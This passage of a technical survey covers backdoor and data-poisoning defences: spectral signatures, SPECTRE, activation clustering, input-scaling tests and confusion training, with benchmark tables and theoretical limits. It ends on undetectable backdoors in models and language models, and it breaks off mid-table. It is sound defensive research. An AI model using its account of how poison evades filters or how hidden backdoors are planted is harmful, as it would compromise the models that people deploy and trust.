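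The problem also occurs with real images, whose pixels are not independent. Tran, Li and Mądry (*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, 2018) compared 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images with 500 poisoned ones and found that raw pixels did not separate the two groups. Distances based on a trained network's features separated them somewhat better, but the groups still overlapped substantially.

Another distance-based filter compares each item with its nearest neighbours in feature space and removes it if most of them have a different label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists such a filter as a defence against feature collision, where, for example, a picture labelled "airliner" lies among correctly labelled jets in feature space. The filter can fail if the attacker adds enough of these pictures that they become one another's nearest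 neighbours.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for the direction in which the poison stands out. They use network features because a model trained on poisoned data has a reason to amplify the trigger, which predicts the label on its own. Their method handles each class separately:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset and record the features R(xᵢ) of every item with the class's label, taken from a late layer.
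2. Subtract the class average R̄ from each.
3. Find the unit vector v along which the centred features vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the centred features as its rows, and also the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
4. Give each item the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄)·v)².
5. Remove the 1.5k items with the highest scores, where k is an upper limit on the number of poisoned items, and retrain from scratch.

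Poison affects v because a small group far from the rest stretches the data in its own direction. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and Δ is the difference between the average features of the two groups, the covariance of the whole class is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ and nothing at right angles to it.

Suppose the class "airliner" has 1,000 pictures, 50 of them poisoned jets, and each picture has two features. Clean features average (0, 0), poisoned ones average (7.2, 9.6), and both groups have variance 1 in every direction. The averages are 12 apart. With ε = 5%, the covariance matrix is

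Σ = [3.46 3.28; 3.28 5.38],

with a semicolon between its rows. Its largest variance is 1 + 0.0475 × 144 = 7.84, along v = (0.6, 0.8), which points straight at the poison. The class average is (0.36, 0.48). A clean picture with features (1, 1) gets a score of 0.8² = 0.64, and a poisoned one with features (7, 10) gets 11.6², or about 135. Removing the 75 highest scores takes out all 50 poisoned pictures and 25 clean ones.

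The guarantee is a lemma with a separation condition. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then there is a cut-off along v such that less than a fraction ε of the clean items lie beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned items lie within it. The example meets the condition, because 144 is more than 6/0.05 = 120. The proof first shows that the ΔΔᵀ term is large enough to turn v towards Δ. It then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the share of any distribution that can lie far from its average, so the features don't have to follow a bell curve.

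The published lemma is stated for every ε below one half, but its proof omits a factor of 1 − 2ε. With the factor restored, the proof works up to about ε = 5%. At ε = 30%, some pairs of distributions meet the lemma's condition but can't be separated in this way.

Even for small ε, the lemma does not guarantee that the filter removes all the poison. At ε = 5%, the filter removes 7.5% of the class, but nearly 5% of the class could be clean items that outscore every poisoned one. In that worst case, the filter removes only a little more than half of the poison. Real features usually separate poisoned items from clean ones better than this.

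The condition becomes harder to meet as poison gets rarer. The gap must be at least 11 times σ when 5% of the class is poisoned, 24 times at 1% and 77 times at 0.1%. A version for finite samples also requires n, the number of items, to be on the order of d·ln n/ε, where d is the number of features. Some later experiments use 4,096 features. With ε = 5%, d/ε alone is then about 80,000, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images.

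The filter nevertheless worked well in the original tests. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures with small marks to one CIFAR-10 class. In one attack, they put a grey pixel on 500 pictures of planes and labelled them "bird". The model then classified 89.8% of new plane pictures with the pixel as birds. The filter removed all but 7 of the 500 pictures, and retraining reduced the rate to 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. With 250 poisoned pictures, the filter missed 57, but the rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single class to increase its natural variation.

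Because the defender doesn't know which class is the target, the rule removes items from every class. With 250 poisoned pictures in one of ten classes, it removes 3,750 pictures, at least 3,500 of them clean. It would also remove 3,750 from a dataset with no poison, so it doesn't test whether a dataset is poisoned.

### Estimating the clean covariance first

The direction of greatest variance may not separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Suppose clean features have variance 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second, and poisoned features have the same distribution shifted by 8 in the second. With ε = 5%, the variance in the second direction rises from 1 to 4.04, but the first still has the greatest variance, and the two groups look the same along it. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) report in *SPECTRE* that the difference between poisoned and clean examples commonly lies in such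 low-variance directions in real data.

A defender who knew the clean covariance could rescale the features so that clean items had variance 1 in every direction. In the example, they would divide the first feature by 10. The variances would become 1 and 4.04, and the poison would stand out in the second feature. But if the defender rescales with the ordinary covariance of the whole class, they also divide the second feature by 2.01. Every direction then has variance 1, so variance no longer reveals the poison.

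SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which limits how much a small group of items can influence the estimated average and covariance. It first reduces the features to a smaller number of dimensions, then estimates the clean covariance, rescales, and gives each item the score

τᵢ = hᵢᵀQhᵢ/Tr(Q), with Q = exp(4(S − I)/(‖S‖ − 1)).

hᵢ is the item's rescaled features, S is the covariance of all the rescaled features, ‖S‖ is its largest variance and I is the identity matrix. In the example, the two directions get weights of e⁰ = 1 and e⁴ ≈ 55, so the second gets about 98% of the total. Replacing the 4 with 0 would weight all directions equally, and replacing it with a very large number would leave only the top direction. Both extremes can fail. Against one attack with 500 poisoned pictures, the top direction alone missed 118, while the intermediate score missed none.

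Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after filtering and retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| Three different pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
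| Wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Wave pattern | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 0.1% |

The second row contrasts with the original paper, where spectral signatures defeated several attacks that used 250 poisoned pictures. The outcome seems to depend heavily on details such as the classes and the position of the pixel.

SPECTRE also selects the class with the highest average score as the target class. This was correct for every attack that worked more than a third of the time. But some class always has the highest average, so the procedure as published would remove items from a clean dataset too.

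A year later, *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) gave a theoretical guarantee. It assumes that clean and poisoned features both follow normal distributions and that the poisoned features vary less than the clean ones. If ε is the poisoned share of the data, the gap between the two groups, measured in clean standard deviations, must exceed a constant times √(ln(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ is below 1 and limits the variance of the poisoned features relative to the clean ones. Filtering then reduces the poisoned share from ε to at most a constant times ε³, with probability 90%. A larger gap allows higher powers of ε.

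This condition tightens much more slowly than the one for spectral signatures as ε shrinks, though the constants are unspecified. The theorem also requires on the order of d²/ε³ items, which is 20 million for 50 features and 5% of the data poisoned, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. So SPECTRE's good results on classes of 5,000 images do not follow from the theorem.

Some poison can survive even when the theorem applies. Wang, Hayase and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many contributors train a model together over many rounds. When 3% of contributors were malicious and training ran for 12,000 rounds, the attack eventually succeeded almost every time against every earlier defence they tried, including two versions of SPECTRE.

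### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that a poisoned network gives clean and poisoned items the same label for different reasons. For example, the network labels a genuine airliner "airliner" because of its shape, but gives a poisoned jet that label because it has the features of a jet together with the trigger. For each class, the defender takes the items' features from the last hidden layer, reduces the number of features, and uses k-means to divide the items into two groups.

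K-means finds two groups in any class, poisoned or not, so the defender needs a rule to decide whether the split is suspicious. One rule flags a group that is much smaller than the other. Another uses the silhouette score, which is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b) over all items, where a is an item's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. A high score means that the groups are well separated.

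A clean class can also split into two distinct clusters, for example aircraft on the ground and aircraft in flight. Tao and colleagues calculated silhouette scores for sets with and without the natural backdoor triggers they had found, and the scores overlapped too much to tell the sets apart. Many clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a test of clustering on a small set of chest X-rays, where 471 of the 1,685 pictures in the target class were poisoned. Clustering caught at least 466 of them in each of five training runs and flagged no clean pictures. On clean CIFAR-10 data, it flagged nothing in three runs but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 pictures in the other two. The runs differed only in the random seed used for training.

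Hayase and colleagues also tested clustering and told the algorithm which of the two groups to remove pictures from. Even with this help, every pixel attack that used at least 250 poisoned pictures worked more than 80% of the time.

### Changing the input

Some tests examine how the model's prediction responds to changes in the input, rather than where the input's features lie. SCALE-UP, introduced by Junfeng Guo and colleagues, makes several copies of a picture, multiplying all the pixel values in each copy by a different number and capping them at the maximum brightness. Its score, called scaled prediction consistency, is the share of copies to which the model gives the same label as the original picture.

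Suppose a defender multiplies a picture's pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and scores the picture by the fraction of these five copies that keep its label. An ordinary picture of a jet soon turns into a white blur, and perhaps one copy in five keeps its label, for a score of 0.2. Multiplication does not change a pure magenta square, because its red and blue are already at the maximum and it has no green. If the square determines the label, all five copies keep the label "airliner" and the score is 1.

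SCALE-UP assumes that multiplying an image's pixel values will change the model's prediction if the image is clean but not if it contains a trigger. The assumption about clean images can fail on simple pictures. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested SCALE-UP on handwritten digits when one class was ten times as large as the others. It caught every poisoned digit but also flagged 56.8% of the clean ones, probably because white digits on a black background look almost the same after multiplication.

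Lin and colleagues propose a test that uses random noise. They make several noisy copies of each picture, measure the largest change in any label's probability for each copy, and average these changes. The test flags pictures with a low average, because their predictions are unusually stable. They set the threshold with conformal p-values from 100 clean reference pictures, at a nominal level of 5%, and give about 6% as the limit on false positives. In their own experiments, however, the false positive rate is as high as 31%. One likely cause is that the model has trained on the suspect pictures but not on the reference pictures, so the two groups are not exchangeable.

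Their detection theorem is also doubtful. It states that the test is guaranteed to flag a poisoned picture whose trigger exceeds a certain size. But if noise disrupts a large trigger, as it does with WaNet, the prediction changes a lot and the test classifies the picture as clean.

### Training a model to expose poison

All these filters examine a model that has been trained in the usual way. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, argues that the defender should change the training so that poison is easier to detect.

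Its method, confusion training, adds a few trusted clean pictures to training with random false labels that keep changing. If the same kind of jet is labelled "helicopter" in one step and "airliner" in the next, the model can't learn to classify jets by their shape. None of the trusted pictures contains the trigger, so the false labels don't interfere with it and the model still fits the poisoned items. The defender then flags the items whose given labels the model still predicts. Like the strongest-feature method, confusion training relies on how poison affects training, so it doesn't require poisoned features to form a separate group.

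Qi and colleagues report that confusion training outperformed earlier methods, worked on malware as well as images, and withstood several attacks designed to defeat it. Their evidence is experimental, and they do not prove that the model must fail on clean items and succeed on poisoned ones.

### Comparisons from 2026

Lin and colleagues compared several methods on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class was twice as large as the others. Each entry gives the share of poisoned images caught, then the false positive rate.

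| Method | Patch | Blended image | Warping | Blended image, made harder to separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 55.6% / 1.2% | 57.9% / 9.6% | 60.0% / 8.2% | 16.1% / 3.9% |
| Activation clustering | 56.1% / 16.1% | 42.7% / 13.5% | 58.3% / 6.7% | 21.3% / 12.6% |
| Confusion training | 75.1% / 12.6% | 84.3% / 10.2% | 92.5% / 15.7% | 77.2% / 8.5% |
| SCALE-UP | 95.8% / 44.0% | 75.7% / 28.4% | 85.4% / 21.1% | 72.4% / 39.7% |
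| Lin and colleagues' noise test | 96.7% / 3.2% | 89.5% / 9.3% | 90.6% / 8.8% | 86.7% / 11.2% |

If 500 of 50,000 pictures had the patch, SCALE-UP would catch about 479 of them but would also flag nearly 22,000 clean pictures. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the others, confusion training caught none of the patched pictures and spectral signatures caught 29.7%.

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10. They gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, neither of which a real defender would know.

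| Attack | Poison rate | SPECTRE | Confusion training | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1% | 94.8% / 0.05% | 95.2% / 4.0% | 98.2% / 1.0% |
| Blended image | 1% | 99.8% / 0.0% | 100% / 1.0% | 100% / 1.1% |
| Blended image, made harder to separate | 1% | 83.4% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 5.6% | 98.6% / 3.6% |
| Reduced colour depth | 1% | 98.0% / 0.02% | 0.0% / 1.6% | 100% / 0.6% |
| Warping | 5% | 53.6% / 2.4% | 96.8% / 3.2% | 99.9% / 1.4% |
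| Clean-label, half of the target class | 5% | 37.5% / 32.9% | 90.8% / 1.7% | 100% / 0.7% |
| Average of all twelve | | 86.0% / 3.1% | 80.3% / 2.8% | 99.7% / 2.0% |

SPECTRE's failure in the sixth row is unsurprising, because poison that makes up half of a class is no longer a small group of outliers.

Yang and colleagues' method, SCR, uses 30 clean pictures per class. It approximates each suspect picture's features with a weighted average of clean features from the same class, then looks for a difference between the two that many pictures share. It examines individual pictures only in classes where this shared difference is unusually strong. On three clean datasets, it found no such class and removed no pictures.

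Without this first step, SCR's average false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%, depending on the dataset. The method fits the direction of the shared difference to the suspect pictures, so even clean suspects score higher along it than the reference pictures do. The first step avoids most of this problem but assumes that the attack has a single target class.

Both papers compare existing methods with a new one of their own, but they report different results for the existing methods. Against the harder blended attack, confusion training detected 77.2% of the poison in one comparison and none in the other. The datasets and settings differed, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how the method would perform elsewhere.

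### When the features do not separate

In a second 2023 paper, on what they call latent separability, Qi and colleagues showed that some attacks produce poisoned items whose features do not separate from those of clean items. The last column of Lin and colleagues' table covers one such attack. Spectral signatures caught 16.1% of its poison, compared with 57.9% for the ordinary blended attack. Subtle triggers can have a similar effect without special design, and the 2021 overview gives the example of a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

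The theorems about spectral signatures and SPECTRE remain true, but they don't apply to these attacks because the gap between the two groups is too small. Suppose the averages in the first two-feature example were 1 apart instead of 12. The poison would add only 0.05 to the variance along Δ, about as much as chance variation would in a class of 1,000, so v could point in almost any direction. Even if v pointed along Δ, removing the 75 highest scores would catch only about 10 of the 50 poisoned pictures.

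A defender can't check the separation condition in advance, because calculating Δ requires knowing which items are poisoned. If the filter finds no unusual direction, the class may be clean, or it may contain poison that doesn't meet the condition.

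## How much harm can poison do while passing a test?

Even if a test misses some poison, there are useful limits on how much the missed poison can lower a model's average accuracy, but these limits provide almost no guarantee against backdoors.

### Average accuracy

Suppose the clean distribution P0 and the poisoned distribution P1 are at most η apart in total variation distance. Then for any fixed model and any loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the model's average losses under P0 and P1 differ by at most η.

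When the loss only records whether the model is right or wrong, this follows from the definition of total variation distance, because "the model is wrong" is an event. For other losses between 0 and 1, the average loss equals the probability that the loss exceeds t, averaged over t from 0 to 1. Each of those probabilities differs by at most η, so the average loss does too.

In the mixture model, when the poison rate is 1%, the distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is at most 1%, even if no test is run. A model that is wrong on 3% of new items from the poisoned source is therefore wrong on at most 4% of clean items.

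This compares one model on two distributions. Comparing a model trained on poisoned data with one trained on clean data requires an assumption about training. Suppose training finds the available model with the lowest error under P1, and the best available model for clean data has error e on that data. The best clean-data model has error at most e + η under P1, so the trained model does too, and the trained model's error on clean data is therefore at most e + 2η. When η = γ, the increase over e is at most 2γ, the same amount that appears in the theory of nasty noise.

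Most training programs minimise a smoother loss rather than the number of errors. That loss can be far above 1 for a single item, so a few extreme items can outweigh many ordinary ones.

### Why the limit does not cover triggers

A small change in average error can hide a large change in a small group. If the group makes up a share p of clean data, an extra average error of η concentrated there raises the group's error rate by η/p. With η = 1%, the error on fighter jets, a fifth of the aircraft collection, could rise by 5 percentage points. For ordinary photographs with a magenta patch, 0.5% of the collection, η/p is 200%, which sets no limit because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

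If a trigger never occurs in clean data, p is zero, and the model can give the attacker's label on every triggered input without changing its average accuracy on clean data.

### A certificate for filtered data

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates an upper limit on average harm when a defender removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier. The attacker knows the n clean items and the defender's algorithm, and adds εn items. The defender keeps only items in a feasible set F, such as those within a certain distance of their class average.

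The argument has four steps:

1. The model's average loss on new clean items is close to its average loss on the clean training items.
2. Losses are never negative, so the total loss on the clean training items is at most the total on those items plus the surviving poison.
3. Training minimises this combined total, so the trained model's total is no higher than that of any other model θ.
4. Against a given θ, the worst attack puts all εn items at the point in F where θ has the highest loss.

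For every θ, the average clean loss after poisoning is therefore at most about

L_clean(θ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y), with the maximum over all (x, y) in F.

Suppose θ has an average clean loss of 0.05 and no item that passes the filter has a loss above 2. With ε = 3%, the limit is 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. If the loss could never exceed 1, the last term would be at most ε even without a filter. If the loss is unbounded, the filter keeps this term finite.

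To find a low upper limit, the algorithm repeatedly picks, of the items that pass the test, the one with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce that loss. The items it picks also form an attack, so the calculation gives both the limit and an example of what an attacker could achieve.

The limit is approximate. It assumes that the dataset is large enough for step 1 and that the filter removes few clean items that matter for training. It also requires a convex loss (one with no false minima where training can get stuck), which excludes neural networks. The calculation requires the clean data, so a defender can use it to assess a filter in advance but not to certify a dataset of unknown origin.

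Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a filter that used the true class averages. On two image tasks, distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even when ε was 30%. The certified limits on the error were 7% and 10%. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, an attack with ε = 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%.

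The attack achieved 23%, but the upper limit for IMDB was considerably higher. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, so an attacker has many ways to write misleading reviews that stay close to a class average.

A real defender has to estimate the class averages from the suspect data, so the attacker can shift those averages. With ε = 30%, this raised the error on handwritten digits from 1% to 40%. With ε of 5% or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image tasks were resilient.

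Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later raised the IMDB error to 29% with the same 3% of poison, despite several common outlier filters (*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, 2018). This is consistent with the certificate, because 23% was not an upper limit.

As with other availability attacks, damage this large is visible in the model's accuracy. On 500 trusted reviews, a model with a 12% error rate makes about 60 mistakes and one with a 23% error rate makes about 115, with random variation typically under 10. A simple accuracy test can therefore detect poison that passes an outlier filter, provided the defender has some trusted reviews and knows that a 12% error rate is achievable.

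### Spare capacity

Accuracy checks don't reveal a backdoor. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) examines which learning problems allow backdoors. In its setting, a true rule gives every clean item one of two labels, and the learner picks any rule from a fixed class that fits all the training data. The attacker adds items with a trigger and a false label. The trigger must not change an item's true label.

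Vulnerability to backdoor attacks depends on the learner's spare memorisation capacity, which is the largest number of non-overlapping sets of inputs to which it could assign labels in every possible combination while still agreeing with the true rule on clean data with probability 1. If the count includes only sets that a trigger can produce, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when the capacity is at least 1. According to the restatement of this result in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), an attacker can plant k backdoors at once when the capacity is k.

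Suppose each input has two measurements. In clean data, the first is +1 or −1 and gives the label, and the second is always 0. The rule "take the sign of the first measurement plus three times the second" is right on all clean data. If the trigger sets the second measurement to 1, a negative input's total becomes −1 + 3 = 2, and the rule classifies it as positive. The unused measurement makes the backdoor possible. A learner restricted to the first measurement couldn't fit the poisoned items, and that failure would be a warning.

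More generally, if linear rules use d measurements but the clean data vary in only s directions, the capacity is at least d − s. The capacity is zero for some linear problems in which clean inputs fill a solid region, because any change to the rule would then change its answers on clean data. It can still be positive when clean inputs fill the space if the learner can use rules more complicated than the true one, because the learner may then be able to change the label at isolated points that have probability zero.

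The number of poisoned items an attacker needs depends on the complexity of the class of rules and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean items. The poison rate can therefore be as small as the attacker likes if the dataset is large enough.

The poison is still detectable in principle. Every poisoned item has a label that the true rule would never give it, so the clean and poison distributions don't overlap. Someone who knew the true rule could recognise any poisoned item from its label, but they would have no need to train a model.

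### Training that resists every possible trigger

Manoj and Blum also consider a defender who knows which triggers are possible but not which one the attacker used. This defender looks for a rule that gives each training item its label no matter which possible trigger is added. The rule's robust loss is the share of items for which at least one possible trigger makes the rule wrong. Minimising this loss is a form of adversarial training.

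On a clean dataset, the true rule has a robust loss of zero. To achieve that on a poisoned dataset, a rule would have to label the clean jets "fighter jet" even with a magenta square added, but label the poisoned jets "airliner". With enough data, no rule in the class can do both by memorising individual pictures. If there is also enough poison, the robust loss stays high and the defender rejects the dataset.

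If the robust loss is low, the model is safe even if some poison remains. Suppose at least 90% of the items are clean and the robust loss on the whole set is 1%. The robust loss on the clean part is at most 1.1%, and with enough data it will be similar on new items. The method can accept a poisoned dataset, but only when the model trained on it resists the possible triggers. In a trial on MNIST digits, the robust training loss rose with the share of poison, and models with a low training loss also had a low robust loss on new data.

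Two theorems connect this kind of training with filtering. If a filter keeps nearly all the clean items and leaves a set on which some rule has a low robust loss, the defender can train a model that resists every possible trigger, even if some poison remains. Conversely, if an algorithm can learn such a model despite the poison, the defender can use that algorithm to build a filter. The equivalence is only approximate, because the second theorem requires the algorithm to tolerate twice as much poison as the filter will face.

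Both theorems assume the defender knows the possible triggers. If a magenta square is not among them, a low robust loss gives no information about magenta squares. Minimising the robust loss can also be impractically slow, and a large neural network may need far more data than anyone has.

### Trigger size and poison rate

Memorisation capacity determines whether a backdoor is possible, but not how well a particular trigger works. Wang and colleagues give limits for triggers that shift every selected input by the same amount. Their measure of error is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct ones. Let r be the average error on the poisoned distribution, and let h be the share of clean inputs that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from their class average, measured in the trigger's direction. For long enough triggers and a simple choice of loss,

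error on clean inputs ≤ (r + C·h)/(1 − γ),
error on triggered inputs ≤ (r + C·h)/γ,

where C is a constant. The h term is there because no model can fit both the clean and the false labels where clean and triggered inputs overlap.

If r + C·h is 0.3%, the error on triggered inputs is at most 6% when the poison rate is 5%. At a poison rate of 0.5%, that limit rises to 60%, while the limit for clean inputs stays at about 0.3%. Too little poison can therefore make the backdoor fail, but it poses little risk to the model's ordinary accuracy. A matching lower bound shows that more poison increases the error on clean data where clean and triggered inputs overlap.

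A larger trigger makes h smaller. In tests with a corner patch on CIFAR-10, doubling the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 (out of 255) raised the attack's success rate from 87% to 99%. If the data follow bell curves, the trigger's length must grow in proportion to √(ln N) for the attack to remain successful by Wang and colleagues' definition, because that definition compares the poisoned model with a clean one, whose error keeps falling as the data grow. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 items requires a trigger about 22% longer.

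In this model, a stronger attack separates the poison from clean data more sharply. A tester who measures along the trigger's direction needs fewer poisoned items to detect the attack, though a person or a distance-based filter may still miss it.

Wang and colleagues leave open the question of when an attack can succeed as the poison rate approaches zero. They suspect the answer depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm. Manoj and Blum prove that such an attack can succeed when the learner fits every training item and has spare capacity.

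### A measured trade-off

*Pick your Poison* measured how the number of poisoned images affects a model-level test. The test first repairs the suspect model using a small set of trusted images. For each class, it then searches for a trigger that works on the original model but not on the repaired one, and scores the model by the difference in the trigger's success rates on the two. The table gives the AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones, where guessing scores 50%.

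| Attack | Poisoned images | Trigger works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, false labels | 5 | 69% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, false labels | 20 | 99% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 750 | 60% | 81% |
| ImageNet, false labels | 100 | 3% | 57% |
| ImageNet, false labels | 4,000 | 93% | 96% |

Within each dataset, the stronger false-label attack was easier to detect. But poisoning five of 50,000 images was enough to create a trigger that worked 69% of the time, and the test was hardly better than guessing at detecting it. Anyone who knew the trigger could have confirmed the backdoor by trying it, so the AUROC was low because the trigger was hard to find, not because the poison had little effect on the model.

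Clean-label poison is also subject to the trade-off between doing harm and passing the test. With 750 correctly labelled images, the trigger worked less often than with five falsely labelled ones, yet the test detected the attack much more reliably.

An attacker who uses very little poison also risks losing the backdoor if the defender repairs the model, which means trying to remove any backdoor it contains. *Pick your Poison* reports that repairing a CIFAR-10 model trained on 10 poisoned images lowered its accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with nearly 2 points for 2,000 images. A defender can therefore repair every model as a precaution and remove many weak backdoors without detecting them.

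The trade-off has been observed for particular attacks and one test, but not proved. On CIFAR-10, detection stopped improving once the trigger worked almost every time. On ImageNet, one clean-label attack worked 46% of the time, while the test's AUROC was only 55%. The ImageNet results come from only a few models per setting, because training them is expensive.

### Unlearnable examples

Some people poison their own data for protection. They make small changes to their photographs before posting them, so that a model trained on the altered photographs does badly on ordinary ones. Researchers call these altered photographs unlearnable examples. The model learns to use the changes as a shortcut to the label instead of learning the content.

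*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) reports that models trained on altered CIFAR-10 pictures were almost 100% accurate on held-out altered pictures but only 10% to 15% accurate on clean ones, where guessing would give 10%. The limit on average harm offers no protection here, because every training picture is altered and the distance between the clean and poisoned distributions can be close to 1.

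The simplest version adds a fixed random pattern to every picture in a class, raising or lowering each colour value by δ. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can make the whole dataset linearly separable, meaning that a linear rule can give every training picture its label. For N pictures in C classes, with d colour values each on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of this is at least

1 − NC(2e^(−dδ²/18) + e^(−d/32)).

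The reason is that a linear rule can use the patterns as weights. A picture's own class pattern then adds dδ² to the score for the correct class, while chance agreement between the patterns and the rest of the picture grows only as √d.

For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and δ = 8/255, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. With the same number of pictures and classes, a guarantee of 95% would require about 310,000 colour values per picture, or roughly 320 × 320 pixels. In practice, the effect appears in much smaller pictures. A linear rule built from the patterns correctly classified 99.9% of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures (49,963 of 50,000), while a linear model trained on the clean pictures reached 46.5%.

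Zhu and colleagues use this difference to test a whole dataset. The defender trains a very simple model on the suspect data and flags the dataset if training accuracy exceeds 70%. A second test adds 0.5 to every colour value in the training pictures, or subtracts 0.5, then measures accuracy on unshifted held-out pictures. The shift disrupts natural features but leaves the planted patterns usable.

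| CIFAR-10 data | Linear model | Two-layer network | Shift by −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.5% | 57.3% | 49.1% |
| Random pattern for each class | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Patterns fitted to each picture to reduce the training error | 99.99% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Patterns designed to increase the error | 82.5% | 97.5% | 99.96% |
| Patterns designed to survive adversarial training | 78.5% | 99.4% | 99.1% |

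According to Zhu and colleagues, unlearnable examples work only when all the training data are altered. The shift test detected all five kinds of poison they tried when 60% of the data were poisoned, but only two at 40%. For these attacks, the poison becomes detectable well before there is enough of it to work.

The linear test is less reliable. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the patterns in the last two rows gave training accuracies of 37% and 40%, compared with 32% for clean data, so the test missed both. A dataset can be unlearnable without being linearly separable. The two-layer network caught both patterns, but strong random cropping and colour changes during training can make it fail. With these changes, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 27% both for clean pictures and for pictures with individually fitted patterns.

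A defender who wants to use the data anyway can exploit the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues combined these random changes with added noise that is hard for a simple network to learn from. When the patterns were fitted to each picture, this raised accuracy on clean test pictures from 10% to 88%.

Zhu and colleagues checked for false alarms on only three clean datasets, and the 70% threshold would not work for all others. A linear model classifies more than 90% of clean MNIST digits correctly, so the test would flag the clean dataset as poisoned. To set the threshold, a defender has to know how well a simple model should do on clean data of the same kind.

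## Can poison be hidden from every efficient test?

The limits described so far, including the theorem that rules out a universal detector, hold even for a defender with unlimited computing power. Poison that such a defender would easily detect might still escape every test that a real defender has the computing power to run.

### Statistical and computational indistinguishability

Two sources are statistically indistinguishable if the total variation distance between them is close to zero. No test can then have more than a tiny advantage in telling them apart, however long it runs.

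Cryptographers often use a weaker condition that considers only efficient tests. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n is a security parameter such as the length of a secret key. Two sources Pₙ and Qₙ are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

|Pr[A flags a sample from Pₙ] − Pr[A flags a sample from Qₙ]|

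is negligible. This means that for large enough n it is smaller than 1/n, 1/n² and every other 1/nᶜ. The definition describes what happens as n grows, and gives no error rate for any particular key length.

A tester with unlimited time can sometimes detect a manipulated dataset that no efficient test can, as a harmless example shows. A pseudorandom function combines a secret key with an input and returns 0 or 1, and without the key no efficient program can tell its answers from coin tosses. An attacker applies such a function, with a 128-bit key, to genuine, correctly labelled photographs and submits 1,000 different ones for which the answer is 0. An efficient tester without the key can hardly do better than guess whether the photographs were selected this way. A tester with unlimited time can try all 2¹²⁸ keys and will find one that gives 0 for every photograph. The chance that any such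 key exists for a clean set is at most about 2¹²⁸/2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the statistical distance between the two kinds of dataset is almost 1.

Like the secret stock of photographs, this attack does not harm the model. Harmful poison is harder to hide because the test described earlier, training a model and trying the trigger, is efficient. The attacker therefore has to keep the trigger secret.

### Undetectable backdoors in trained models

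The main proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden concern models rather than training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide on loans. A dishonest company could replace the agreed training program with one that returns a model and a secret key. The company can then use the key to alter any input slightly so that the model changes its answer. The backdoor is undetectable if the models from the two programs are computationally indistinguishable.

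In black-box undetectability, the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers, while the white-box version gives the tester the complete model, including every weight. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing many altered inputs does not help someone who lacks the key make new ones.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) studies companies that scramble every network before release, for instance to protect trade secrets. It assumes a tool called indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs. If two programs have the same size and always give the same answers, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart.

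| Theorem | Honest training | Tester's access | Assumption | Non-replicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Any procedure | Black-box | One-way functions exist | Yes |
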